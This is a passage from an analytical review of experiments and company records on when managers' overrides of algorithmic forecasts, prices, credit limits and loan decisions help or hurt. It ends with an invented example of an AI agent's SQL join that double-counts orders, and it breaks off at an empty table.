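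Full involvement halved the error for established products over 13 weeks, but more than doubled it for new products over both two and 13 weeks. Limited involvement did best for established products over two weeks. For new products, no involvement and limited involvement did not differ significantly. Revilla and colleagues conclude that people help most when uncertainty is low and the forecast is long-range. They argue that forecasters mistake noise for a trend when the sales history is short or erratic, while a long history lets them spot what is truly unusual.

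This seems to contradict the car parts experiments, in which people did best on new products. The age of a product may matter less than whether people have a good source of information about it. Car parts buyers could ask suppliers who had seen demand from dealers. The Chinese retailer already sent its demand indicators for the next 13 weeks to the forecasting system, so the forecasters may have had less to add about new products.

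Experiments on pricing for business customers only partly fit this explanation. *Automating the B2B Salesperson*, by Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, fitted a model to each salesperson's past prices and tested it in a field experiment at a retailer. The thesis version, *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing*, reports that the model usually earned more because it was more consistent, but that people did better with uncommon products and unfamiliar clients. As with car parts, people had an advantage where past data were thin. A company can't safely adopt another firm's rule about new products without asking what its own staff know.

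The forecasting results also warrant caution. Revilla and colleagues analysed only the last of the 50 weeks, which ended in April 2020. The pandemic had disrupted Chinese retail by then, which may have affected human and automated forecasts differently. They treat new products as the uncertain ones, but the system's 13-week forecasts were worse for established products. Only about a quarter of all products were new, so the group with both new products and full human involvement was probably small. They also measured accuracy, which is an unreliable guide to profit.

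### Two weeks at one company

Short trials can miss effects that take time to develop. In a pharmacy chain experiment, *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing*, store managers received the authority to set prices but only began to use it after two months. A two-week trial would have shown no effect. Managers who see which of their overrides failed might also improve over a year, but neither Zalando experiment lasted long enough to test this.

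Unsold stock is a more immediate problem in fashion. When Zalando blocked overrides, far fewer items sold, and the rest stayed in the warehouse. For example, blocking might raise profit by €300 over 13 days but leave 50 more jackets unsold. The company would end up €200 worse off if each of those jackets later lost €10 in a clearance sale, but €800 better off if each earned €10. Managers often discount a product because they think there is too much of it, so profits over a fortnight could undervalue their overrides. The newer pricing system includes an estimate of what leftover stock will earn, but the researchers' tests of it lasted only 4 to 10 days.

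Results from a single firm are also hard to generalize, because each experiment tested one algorithm against one group of managers with their own incentives and sources of information. Zalando's managers, for instance, could only lower prices, so the results don't cover overrides that raise them. Most of the researchers on both Zalando papers also worked for the company. The best remedy is for a company to block a random share of its own overrides, which requires little more than recording what managers proposed. Smaller retailers would need a longer test, since even Zalando could not determine in 13 days whether its overrides were profitable on average.

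The value of human intervention is hardest to test for rare emergencies. Birr and colleagues mention the start of the pandemic in 2020 as a time when staff needed to be able to intervene by hand. A trial in an ordinary fortnight would show no benefit from that ability, even if one emergency every ten years made it worth keeping. A company could meet this need by keeping an emergency override for whole categories or countries, without letting managers change individual prices every week.

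## Field experiments in lending and investment advice

Four field experiments in lending and investment advice randomised different things: who decided on a loan, how freely lenders could depart from an algorithm's credit limit, what lenders saw of the algorithm's reasoning, and whose advice a customer received. A finding that people helped therefore means something different in each experiment. The algorithms all date from 2022 or earlier.

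### An algorithm in place of underwriters

In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) studied 140,000 car loan applications randomly assigned either to human underwriters, who decide whether to grant a loan and on what terms, or to an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit, and their default rate was 6.8% lower. For example, if 10% of the human underwriters' loans had defaulted, the algorithm's rate would have been about 9.3%.

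The algorithm's loans also carried higher interest rates, according to Jansen and colleagues. Higher rates usually make loans harder to repay, so higher rates with fewer defaults suggest that the algorithm was better at matching price to risk. The higher rates also mean that borrowers paid for part of the gain. The 10.2% figure is for profit per loan, and total profit also depends on how many loans each process produces.

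People and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, people's results became much worse while the algorithm's stayed fairly stable. Jansen and colleagues attribute this partly to people's limited capacity to analyse complicated problems. Lenders therefore have reason to be cautious about automating the easy loans and keeping people for the hard ones, since those were the loans on which people did worst in this study.

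The other explanation is incentives. An agency conflict arises when employees gain from a decision that costs their employer money. Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 600 and pays its underwriters partly by the number of loans they make. An underwriter then has a reason to raise a score of 595 to 600. The gap between people and the algorithm was wider at thresholds where such conflicts were likely. Still, the experiment randomised only who decided, so both explanations are less certain than the overall result.

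This experiment compares people with an algorithm that replaces them, so it can't show whether underwriters with private information could have improved the algorithm's decisions, as people did in the house price experiment.

### A slider for changing credit limits

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested whether lenders have useful knowledge of this kind. The lenders were 428 suppliers that offered trade credit, meaning they let business customers pay later. All subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network predicted whether each customer would pay on time. The service turned the prediction into a score from 0 to 100 and recommended a credit limit. It started with the most the supplier could reasonably lend to a customer with a perfect score and reduced that amount according to the actual score.

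Many suppliers required staff to attach the service's report to each loan approval, and some required a senior manager's permission to depart from the recommended limit. From 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers could change the limit in the report itself. Their staff saw a line with a marker at the recommended limit, and could drag the marker left towards "conservative" or right towards "aggressive". The instructions told them to move it if they had private information about the customer. Staff at the other suppliers still saw the recommended limit only as a number.

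The suppliers without the slider also departed from the model's recommendations. Before the experiment, loans in both groups differed from the recommended limit by about 51% on average, and the slider widened that gap by roughly 18 percentage points. The experiment therefore compares more discretion with less, and it can't show how full automation would have performed.

Suppliers with the slider did not lend noticeably more in total. They made many small cuts and a few large increases, and moved credit towards customers with lower scores. Late payments still fell. Costello and colleagues report a 13% larger fall in the share of lending that slipped from on time to up to 30 days late. Because they measure late payment as a share of the loan, this appears to mean 13 percentage points. A credit score from another company, Experian, rose by 2.8 points more on a 100-point scale.

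The direction of these results is more believable than their size. For instance, the estimated drop in the share of loans sent to a collection agency, 0.6 percentage points relative to the other group, is about as large as the slider group's starting rate. The researchers observed only two months of payments and did not register their subgroups in advance. Costello also sat on the service's advisory board.

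Discretion helped most with private companies that had no Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn account. Late payment in this group fell by about 18 percentage points more with the slider. The slider made no clear difference for private companies with social media accounts or for companies listed on a stock exchange.

The likely reason is that a supplier hears things about an obscure customer that no database contains. One lender's file included the note "Heard rumor that they lost their largest customer." Lenders had recorded a comment about the customer for 18% of the loans where they departed most from the model and 6% of those where they departed least. They also adjusted limits more for new customers than for old ones. They told the researchers that they investigate new customers thoroughly, while the model has few past transactions to learn from. Buyers of car parts had a similar advantage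 with new products.

Costello and colleagues infer that the model was already using online data to do part of the lender's job. This is plausible, but companies with social media accounts are probably better documented in other ways too. A current language model could also read the lenders' notes.

### Late payments and extra sales

Discretion seems to have made payment worse among customers that many suppliers were competing for. Late payment rose by an estimated 25 percentage points, but the margin of error included zero. The share of loans sent for collection also rose, by a small but statistically significant amount.

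Suppliers with the slider also received more orders, so they may have knowingly accepted late payment to win sales. Costello and colleagues report a 68% larger rise in orders, but their estimate is on a logarithmic scale, so it implies a near doubling, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 270%. A doubling is hard to believe when total credit did not change. The figures also cover all of each supplier's orders, so they don't show whether the extra ones came from the contested customers.

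Suppliers in this network did face a trade-off between avoiding unpaid bills and making profitable sales, because they charged no interest and made their money on the goods. Suppose a supplier sells goods that cost $7,000 for $10,000, and there is a 20% chance that the customer never pays. The expected profit is 0.8 × $3,000 − 0.2 × $7,000 = $1,000. The sale is worth making if the risk of nonpayment is below 30%, but a model trained only to avoid unpaid bills would classify the customer as bad.

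Costello and colleagues suggest that people balance several aims, while a model is usually built to optimize one. But a supplier could build its profit margin into the software once, as with the costs of card fraud, instead of having people correct each credit limit.

### When the algorithm's reasons contradict its answer

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, tested a workflow in which loan evaluators made their own decision on each application, saw an algorithm's recommendation, and then made a final decision. The experiment varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant, and whether they saw the main reasons behind the recommendation. In all four combinations, the final decisions were better than those of people alone or the algorithm alone, which is synergy, even though the algorithm was already highly accurate.

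In an interview with ASU News, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu says that the improvement came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected the algorithm's mistakes. One useful clue was what the researchers call self-contradiction, where the factors the algorithm highlights don't fit together or don't fit the case. For example, the algorithm might recommend refusing an applicant but list a steady salary and three loans repaid on time as its main reasons. An evaluator could suspect a mistake there without having any private information.

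Seeing the reasons improved evaluators' overrides but did not make them much more frequent. When a decision is yes-or-no and both kinds of error count equally, overrides improve accuracy if more than half of them are right. Suppose an evaluator overrides 50 of 1,000 recommendations, or 5%. If 27 of the overrides are right, the evaluator fixes 27 errors and introduces 23, for a net gain of four correct decisions. If 35 of the same 50 are right, the net gain is 20.

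The improvement was mainly that fewer good borrowers were rejected. Approvals of borrowers who later defaulted did not rise significantly. According to ASU News, the gain came from corrections in disputed cases, not from a general lowering of standards. A lender could not see this gain in its ordinary records.

Lu's research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, reports that showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons increased the benefit of working together when they had rich information, but reduced it when they had little. This is probably because evaluators with few facts about an applicant have little to check the reasons against. The same page summarises a related study by Lu and Zhang, in which people reduced defaults below the algorithm's level only when they had both extensive information and explanations. With both, evaluators reconsidered details they had overlooked and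 treated men and women more equally.

Wang and colleagues found that evaluators who reasoned differently from the algorithm disagreed with it more, but the extra disagreement did not improve the results, and too much of it made them worse. All the evaluators decided first, so the experiment does not show whether doing so is a good safeguard. Since the researchers could measure self-contradiction, a lender's software could probably do the same and send only the contradictory cases to a person.

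### Advice with a banker behind it

A person can also add value by making customers more willing to follow good advice. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested this with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. They trained a neural network on about a million past loans. It correctly predicted whether the borrower would default for 73% of the loans it had not seen.

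Next, 27 bankers each assessed ten loans, saw the AI's risk rating and made a final recommendation. They could earn €10 for a correct one. Their final recommendations differed from the AI's in 30% of cases. On average, they were three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The published figures imply a 95% interval of roughly eight points worse to two points better. The bankers saw the same seven facts about each loan as the AI, so they had little opportunity to contribute private information.

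The researchers then recruited customers at two branches and analysed the decisions of 130. Each customer decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans, received advice, and decided again. One group was told that the advice came from an AI, and another that it came from a banker working with an AI. A further group received the banker's AI-assisted advice but was told only about the banker. The AI and the banker with AI were each right on seven of the ten loans.

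For four of the loans, the two sources gave identical advice. Customers followed it 79% of the time when they knew a banker had worked on it with the AI, and 68% of the time when it came from the AI alone. After adjusting for differences between customers, Yang and colleagues put the gap at 15.5 percentage points. Their analysis includes all ten loans but allows for a separate effect of each piece of advice on each loan, so this estimate also depends on the four loans with identical advice. The gap was larger for risky loans and not statistically significant for safer ones.

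Expected accuracy apparently does not explain why customers followed the banker. They followed the advice about as often when they heard only about a banker, so the idea of two advisers combining their strengths was not what persuaded them. In an online follow-up, 87 participants received the same advice and learned that it was right about 70% of the time. Those who believed a banker was involved still followed it slightly more often, 71% of the time against 65%, although participants had expected bankers to be right less than 70% of the time.

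Yang and colleagues attribute the effect to emotional trust, which means feeling comfortable relying on an adviser. Participants who were unsure of their own decisions felt more of this trust with a banker. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself, because the sample was small and only emotional trust, out of five possible explanations, reached statistical significance.

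### Trust in good and bad advice

Let Δ be the increase in the share of customers who follow the advice, and q the share of recommendations that are right. With two options, a customer who follows the advice is right with probability q, and one who does the opposite is right with probability 1 − q. The share of right decisions therefore changes by

Δ × (2q − 1)

If Δ is 15.5 percentage points and q is 70%, the share of customers' decisions that are right rises by 6.2 percentage points, even though the banker has not improved the advice. If q is 40%, the same trust lowers that share by 3.1 points.

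Yang and colleagues estimate that customers' payoffs were 45% higher with the banker, but this overstates the likely gain in money. They analysed the logarithm of the payoff plus one, which gives total losses very heavy weight. Suppose one group loses the whole €100 on 20% of loans and the other on 12%, and both keep €100 on the rest. The average payoff rises from €80 to €88, or 10%, but the logarithmic method gives an increase of about 45%.

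The researchers warn that a human in the loop can lead customers to rely on poor advice. The danger is greatest if the AI gets worse and the banker doesn't notice, as many physicians failed to in the heart sound trial. The banker's involvement would then reassure customers when they should be suspicious. A bank may also be tempted to skimp on review, because customers can't see whether the banker examined each recommendation or approved 200 in an hour. A bank that advertises human involvement should measure how many bad recommendations its bankers stop.

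Other studies described in the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* suggest that human involvement makes advice more persuasive only under some conditions. In an experiment by Greiner and colleagues, people estimating Airbnb prices relied more on an algorithm when they heard that it incorporated human expertise. But Kormylo and colleagues found that people rejected advice from human experts who might betray them, and earned 20% less as a result. They did not reject an algorithm's advice when the monetary risk was the same. A bank known for pushing its own products might therefore do better to offer advice from an AI.

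Customers must also believe they are dealing with a person. In a field experiment at a meal delivery company, AI suggestions helped service agents reply faster. The faster replies annoyed customers who had just used a chatbot, because they suspected they were still talking to one.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Comparison | What people could add | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues | People against an algorithm | Not tested, since nobody combined the two | Conflicts near some approval thresholds |
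| Costello and colleagues | More discretion against less | News and impressions from dealing with customers | Suppliers also wanted sales |
| Wang and colleagues | People with an algorithm against either alone | Noticing reasons that did not fit | Not varied |
| Yang and colleagues | Advice from a banker with AI against AI alone | Customers' trust, but no extra facts | Bankers earned money for correct advice |

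Differences in the information people could add explain much of the apparent conflict between the two largest lending experiments. A complex loan and an obscure borrower may both seem difficult to assess, and an algorithm might report low confidence in either. A person may have nothing to add on a complex loan and simply find it harder to analyze, but an obscure borrower's supplier may know that the borrower has just lost a big customer.

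Such information can also become less useful when many applicants write with a language model. In another experiment described on Lu's page, 59 professional evaluators judged 1,000 small-loan applications, and the researchers varied the share of applicants who had used a language model to write theirs. When 15% to 30% had used one, evaluators approved more of the good borrowers without more defaults. At 60% to 75%, the applications sounded alike, and evaluators put in less effort and made worse decisions.

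Incentives affect whether people use what they know for the company's benefit. The bankers in Yang and colleagues' experiment earned money only for accuracy, and bankers with sales targets might have given worse advice. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on company records from a small-business lender. Loan officers there added more profit when they used more soft information, which is hard to quantify, and less when their interests conflicted more with the lender's.

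Incentives can also depend on who sees the AI's output. Lu's page describes an unfinished paper on a purchasing experiment at a Chinese environmental technology company. Buyers who saw the AI's recommendations put in less effort, and costs rose. When only their managers saw the recommendations, the buyers worked harder.

The same people can appear helpful or unhelpful depending on the outcome measured. A bank that measured only the accuracy of its advice would see no reason to pay the German bankers, while one that measured customers' final decisions might. Similarly, a supplier's credit department could object to the slider because contested customers paid late, while its sales department welcomed the orders. To settle the disagreement, they would need to calculate the profit from those customers after unpaid bills, which the experiment did not measure.

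## Company records of forecasts and overrides

Few companies block their managers' decisions at random, but many record what the system recommended and what managers did instead. These records are most useful in demand forecasting, where the company can compare the system's forecast and the planner's forecast with the same actual sales.

The difference between the two errors is called forecast value added:

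forecast value added = error of the system's forecast − error of the adjusted forecast

Suppose the system forecast demand of 100 packs, a planner raised the forecast to 130, and customers bought 110. The system missed by 10 packs, or 9% of demand, and the planner by 20 packs, or 18%, so the planner's value added was −9 percentage points. Suppose also that in the previous month the system forecast 120, the planner changed this to 105, and customers bought 100. The errors were 20% and 5%, so the value added was +15 points. Over the two months, the planner improved the forecast by an average of 3 points.

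The calculation needs only the two forecasts and the sales figure for each product and period, so 100 products with weekly forecasts produce 5,200 rows a year. In *FVA*, an article for forecasting managers, Gilliland (2013) recommends also scoring a naive forecast, which repeats the last period's sales. In Gilliland's example, the error is 50% for the naive forecast, 40% for the software's forecast and 42% after managers' changes. The consumer goods company Newell Rubbermaid found in its own records that overrides also made its forecasts two percentage points worse. The mattress maker Tempur-Pedic stopped requiring its salespeople to adjust every forecast and instead challenged them to "beat the nerd in the corner", which reduced pointless changes.

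This comparison works even though planners choose which forecasts to adjust, because every adjusted forecast has its own unadjusted version. But since planners adjust only some forecasts, a company can't learn from the records how they would have done on the ones they left alone.

Lenders have no such pair of results, and neither does a shop that decides not to stock a part, because the shop records no sales of that part. Researchers who study these decisions have to estimate the missing outcome, and their findings depend on how they estimate it.

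### Adjustments by size and direction

The largest analysis of forecast records, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Human adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias (a consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low) for only just over half of products. Results vary widely between datasets. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) reports that the share of cases in which accuracy improved ranged from 16.5% in one dataset to 84.4% in another.

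Random changes would add noise and make the forecasts for most products worse. Since just over half of the planners' changes improved forecasts, the planners in these studies must have contributed something, though perhaps not enough to cover the cost of their time.

Downward adjustments usually helped, particularly large ones. Upward adjustments were more likely to do harm, yet planners had raised over 56% of the forecasts.

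Fildes and Goodwin (2007) found much the same pattern in an earlier study of four British-based companies, *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*. They collected more than 60,000 forecasts, and to understand the reasons for the pattern, they interviewed the planners and sat in on their meetings. Planners at a food manufacturer changed 91% of the system's forecasts. A pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time. At the three non-retail companies, the planners' changes reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points.

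Large adjustments produced most of the benefit. Small ones made little difference, and the journal paper on the same data, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, reports that they often reduced accuracy. Fildes and Goodwin think planners make large changes only when they have good information, because senior managers will question them if a large change goes wrong. Planners seemed to make many of the small changes mainly to show that they had done some work.

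More than a third of the upward adjustments at these three companies were in the wrong direction. For example, a planner might raise a forecast from 600 to 650 when sales turned out to be 580. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that avoiding half of these mistakes would have improved accuracy by 7 points, and that banning all upward adjustments would have raised the gain from 3.6 points to more than 20.

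The last figure probably exaggerates the harm, because percentage errors tend to be larger when forecasts are too high than when they are too low. A miss of 50 units is a 100% error if the forecast was 100 and customers bought 50, but a 50% error if the forecast was 50 and customers bought 100. Davydenko and Fildes (2013) conclude in *Measuring forecasting accuracy* that many common error measures are unsuited to judging adjustments to forecasts for individual products. A ban would also stop planners from allowing for a promotion the system doesn't know about, and Fildes and Goodwin do not recommend one.

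They blame the bad upward adjustments on optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage. The problem was different at the fourth company, a national retailer, where planners' upward adjustments doubled the average error from 32% to 65%. These planners were often estimating how much stock the shops needed so that they would rarely run out, and calling the result a forecast. Scoring those numbers as forecasts of likely demand was unfair, but other managers could easily have made the same mistake.

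This confusion extends beyond one retailer. In an experiment with 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters, Fahimnia and colleagues found that participants were especially likely to forecast too high when a product was on promotion and the company had a high target for avoiding shortages. In earlier experiments they describe, forecasters allowed for such targets even when they were told not to and earned more for accurate forecasts. Forecasters can therefore score poorly on value added because they misunderstand what the forecast is for. Fildes and Goodwin suggest estimating the most likely demand first, then adjusting for the costs of shortages and leftover stock.

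### What prompted the adjustments

The usual argument for letting planners change forecasts is that they have relevant information the algorithm lacks. Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that planners used such information effectively. In an earlier version of the paper, quoted in Doherty's *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added* (2024), they report that planners responded more to the numbers on their screens, such as the system's current forecast, its last error and their own last adjustment. One adjustment tended to lead to another in the same direction. The software already has these numbers, so a planner who reacts to them adds nothing it couldn't calculate.

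The evidence on this point is indirect, because none of the six datasets included the planners' reasons. Companies seem to be bad at recording them. In a survey that accompanied the four-company study, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively. Even a one-word reason for each adjustment would let a company calculate separately the value added by adjustments based on promotions, news from customers and hunches.

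Doherty doubts that value added can ever identify good judgment. A marketing manager might raise a forecast because of a new slogan, and demand might then rise for some unrelated reason. This is a fair objection to a score based on one month, but a much weaker one to a score based on several hundred forecasts, since luck alone would not keep making them more accurate. The manager could still be right for the wrong reason, which matters if the company wants to know whether the skill will last.

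Doherty's other main objection, that more accurate forecasts do not necessarily make more money, is harder to answer, and the car parts experiment in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* supports it. Departments that know they will be scored may also make changes just to look useful. Doherty works for Lokad, which sells supply chain software, and recommends the company's general approach of minimising financial losses instead of forecast errors. But Doherty accepts that a single analysis of value added is a good way to correct planners' overconfidence.

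The forecasting systems that planners adjust are also getting better. Doherty cites a forecasting competition based on Walmart sales in which the 50 best methods all used machine learning and beat the standard statistical methods. The competition didn't include planners, so it doesn't show whether they would have improved the winning forecasts. But the four-company data date from before 2007, and a planner who could improve on the software of that time might not improve on a current model.

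A company can often get more from its planners by correcting their adjustments statistically. Fildes and colleagues improved accuracy by removing the bias from the adjusted forecasts. For example, if planners raise forecasts by 50 units on average, but sales in those weeks exceed the system's forecast by only 20, the software could apply 40% of each increase. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* tested a more flexible method, in which an algorithm learns how much weight to give human judgment. In a laboratory experiment combined with a field study, this method was more accurate than letting people change the forecast directly. The planner still supplies information under this arrangement but no longer has the final say.

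### Stocking decisions at a car parts retailer

In FM magazine, Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole describe their study of an American car parts retailer that supplies nearly half a million different parts. An average store has room for about 25,000. A model recommends which parts each store should stock, and a handful of managers can override it, but the company has no second number to score for this decision.

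In the product category that Choi and her co-authors examined, managers overrode about 48% of the recommendations. The researchers judged that 53% of all decisions were right, counting both justified overrides and justified acceptances. In 38% of cases, managers overrode the model when they probably shouldn't have, and in about 10% they accepted a recommendation they might have improved on. These figures allow a rough estimate of how often the model was right.

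| | Managers overrode | Managers accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation needed changing | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Recommendation was sound | 38% | 42% | 80% |

On these figures, the managers were right 53% of the time and would have been right about 80% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. They overrode half of the recommendations that needed changing and nearly half of those that didn't, so in this category as a whole their overrides had almost nothing to do with whether the model was wrong.

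This calculation goes beyond the article's analysis, and the true gap may be smaller. Some of the 38% may be cases where the model was wrong and the manager changed its recommendation in the wrong direction. The classification is also an estimate, because nobody can know how many of a part a store would have sold if it never stocked it.

The article itself is more favourable to the managers because it concentrates on the conditions in which they helped. They improved stocking decisions for parts with volatile demand, and their judgment was more valuable for new parts, where the model had little sales history to learn from. Buyers in the field experiment on vetoes also did best with new car parts, though this agreement is weaker evidence if both studies used the same retailer. The result on volatile demand is harder to reconcile with the Chinese retail experiment, in which Revilla and colleagues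 found that people helped most when uncertainty was low.

Managers did not concentrate their overrides on these cases nearly enough. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one. If managers overrode 48% of recommendations for the older part, they would have overridden only about 50% for the new one.

Pressure from independent store owners made the overrides worse. Some stores belong to the retailer and others to independent owners, who have to pay for the stock themselves. These owners were careful with cash and, according to the managers, saw the model as a ploy to sell them more parts. Managers overrode recommendations equally often for both kinds of store, but 37% of overrides at independent stores removed a part the model recommended, compared with 7% at the company's own stores. Many of the parts removed at independent stores would probably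 have sold.

Better information about demand would not solve this, because the managers were doing what the owners wanted. Choi and her co-authors suggest selling on consignment, where the store pays for a part only after a customer buys it. The owner then has much less reason to resist stocking it.

A summary of the underlying research report, AICPA & CIMA's *Predictive Analytics* (2023), adds that analysts who specialised in choosing the assortment made worse decisions than generalists, and that the value of overrides depended on gathering varied information that the model could not capture. Perhaps the generalists heard more from other parts of the business, while the specialists mostly looked at the same data the model used. If so, putting a dedicated expert in charge of reviewing a system could be a mistake.

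### A lender that brought people back

A small-business lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang has tried three ways of approving loans. Loan officers made the decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, newly hired loan officers have made the final decision after seeing the AI's recommendation. Because regulators had capped interest rates, the AI could no longer make up for risk by charging more, and it refused so many applicants that the business struggled to grow. The company brought people back for that reason, not because it thought the AI predicted badly.

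Chen and colleagues analysed about 18,500 loans that loan officers approved in 2024. For each application, the AI examined more than 20,000 variables and recommended whether to lend, how much, for how long and at what interest rate. An officer then met online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who had taken the application. On average, the officers lent 162,000 yuan at 14.5% interest, while the AI recommended 127,000 yuan at 18.2%. The AI had advised refusing 60.9% of the loans the officers approved.

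To measure what the officers added, Chen and colleagues calculated

100 × (profit on the officer's terms − estimated profit on the AI's terms) / amount lent

The officers' contribution averaged about −0.5%, a loss of 500 yuan for every 100,000 lent. But the median was almost exactly zero, and the contribution was positive for 52% of loans. A few very bad results pulled the average down.

The size of the loans explains much of this. Suppose an officer lends 200,000 yuan for a year at 14%, where the AI recommended 100,000 at 18%. If the borrower repays, the officer's loan earns 28,000 in interest and the AI's would have earned 18,000, so the officer's contribution is the extra 10,000, or +5% of the amount lent. If the borrower defaults and the lender loses half of the loan, the officer's loan loses 100,000 and the AI's would have lost 50,000, so the officer's contribution is −25%.

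The average depends heavily on how Chen and colleagues estimated the AI's profit. They assumed that each borrower would have repaid the same proportion of the loan on the AI's terms, even at a higher interest rate. This probably overstates the AI's profit, because some borrowers would have turned the loan down or had more trouble repaying it. Where the AI advised refusal, they still counted the profit from the loan it would have offered. The −0.5% therefore mostly reflects the officers' choice of amount, rate and term, and is little evidence of whether they were right to approve loans that the AI would have refused. Those loans earned less than the ones both approved, but if they earned anything and the lender had money to spare, approving them raised its total profit, which was the reason for hiring the officers.

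The records also omit every application the officers refused. When an officer turned down someone the AI had recommended accepting, the lender may have avoided a default or lost a good customer. These refusals could be the most valuable thing the officers did or the most damaging, and data on approved loans can't show which.

Chen and colleagues were more interested in when officers did better or worse. The table gives the difference in the officers' contribution between loans with and without each feature, as a percentage of the amount lent.

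| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | 7.7% | +0.9 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit | 8.3% | +0.6 |
| Officer wrote a long comment | 26.9% | +0.5 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same place | 5.0% | −1.1 |
| Officer had approved fewer loans than colleagues | 55.1% | −0.7 |
| Approved in the last working hour on a Friday | 2.9% | −0.6 |
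| Borrower had loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1.4 |
| Approved in the half hour before dinner | 8.0% | −0.4 |

The first three features are signs of soft information. For example, one officer noted that a client had a court case pending "but he is the plaintiff", which makes the case much less worrying than it would seem from a bare record of the lawsuit. The next three are about incentives and personal ties. Officers who approved more loans were likely to get a larger bonus, and the company displayed everyone's progress on a big screen in their meeting room.

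Tiredness seems to have mattered less than complexity. Officers did slightly worse before dinner and during the busiest hours, but neither effect was statistically significant once the analysis included all the other features. The largest difference in the table is for a measure of complexity, whether the borrower also owed money elsewhere.

Some of these differences may reflect the borrowers rather than the officers' judgment. Officers generally lent more than the AI recommended, so their contribution was bound to look better with borrowers who repaid and worse with those who didn't. A borrower whose children offer to help with the payments may be safer to lend to, and one with several other loans may be riskier. The results for Fridays and for officers who had fallen behind are easier to attribute to judgment, since there is less reason to think that those borrowers were different.

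In July 2024 the lender began to weigh the default rate on an officer's past loans as heavily as the number of approvals when it evaluated officers. After the change, most signs of soft information were associated with larger gains, and shared origins and Friday afternoons no longer had a clear effect. The pressure on officers who lagged behind their colleagues did not ease. Complex loans and tiredness did more harm than before, perhaps because officers were now trying harder on each case. The company changed the rule for everyone at once, so some of these differences may come from other changes during the year, such as officers' growing experience.

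### Why Zara's managers departed from recommended prices

Zara's managers had no such conflict of interest when they set clearance prices, because their pay rose with the revenue they brought in, which the company's pricing system was designed to maximise. They still ignored many of its recommendations. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, analysed the records of seven clearance sales. In the winter of 2010, managers followed the recommended price 61.0% of the time for countries where Zara owns the shops and 46.4% of the time for countries where franchisees own them.

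Typically the system recommended leaving a price alone and the manager cut it anyway. Before the system was introduced, managers had divided the remaining stock by weekly sales to see how long it would last, and cut the price if the stock would outlast the sale. For instance, 300 jackets selling at 20 a week would last 15 weeks, too long for a 12-week sale. Many managers evidently kept thinking this way. The longer the stock would last, the more often they overrode the recommendation and the further they moved the price.

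The old rule can lose money because selling everything does not always earn the most. If a shop can sell 60 of 100 coats at €50 or all 100 at €25, the higher price brings in €3,000 and the lower one €2,500. But unsold coats are easier to see than the revenue lost by cutting the price too far. The system's screen made this worse by displaying stock and speed of sale as prominently as the old reports had.

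Managers also liked to merge groups of products at a single price, which left them fewer prices to set. In countries with Zara's own shops, each extra price to set within a product group raised the chance that managers would depart from the system's recommendation by 2.6 percentage points. Franchise managers, however, relied on the system slightly more when they had more prices to set. A heavy workload can therefore either increase or reduce people's reliance on an algorithm.

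In 2011 Zara began showing managers the revenue measure that the system was maximising, but this made no significant difference to how often they followed its recommendations. In 2012 it added the same manager's figure for the same week of the previous year, which gave managers something to compare the current figure with. Franchise managers then followed recommendations about 9.5 percentage points more often, relative to managers of Zara's own shops.

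Zara made each change everywhere at once, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment. The franchise managers followed the system less to begin with and may have been catching up anyway. Managers who had followed it least raised their rate by 15 points, while those who had followed it most dropped by 5. An unusual season before the change for some managers could partly explain this pattern. Clearance revenue relative to the value of the stock also improved between 2010 and 2013, but other things changed in those three years, and the records don't show how much of the improvement came from following more recommendations.

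## Tests of generative AI on analysts' work

The systems in the last few sections each produced one kind of output, such as a forecast, a price or a credit limit, which a person could accept or change. Generative AI can also do much of the analyst's work. Suppose a manager at an online shop asks, "Why did margin fall last quarter?" To answer, an analyst has to decide how to define margin, query the company's database for the figures, compare the quarters, and work out what caused the change. An AI agent, a language model that can run queries and programs and act on the results, can attempt all four steps.

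### A query that hides the answer

In this invented example, the shop takes 1,000 orders a quarter. Each order brings in $100, the goods cost $60, and each parcel costs $10 to send. In spring, every order goes out in one parcel. In summer, the shop opens a second warehouse, and half the orders go out in two. If margin means the share of revenue left after paying for goods and delivery, it falls from 30% to 25%.

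Databases usually keep orders and parcels in separate tables, so the agent has to join them. In SQL, the standard language for database queries, it might write:

```
SELECT SUM(o.revenue - o.product_cost - p.shipping_cost) / SUM(o.revenue)
FROM orders o JOIN parcels p ON o.order_id = p.order_id
WHERE o.quarter = 'summer'
```

The join creates one row per parcel, so an order sent in two parcels appears twice, and the query counts its revenue and the cost of its goods twice. The query still runs without a warning.

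| | Revenue | Goods | Delivery | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
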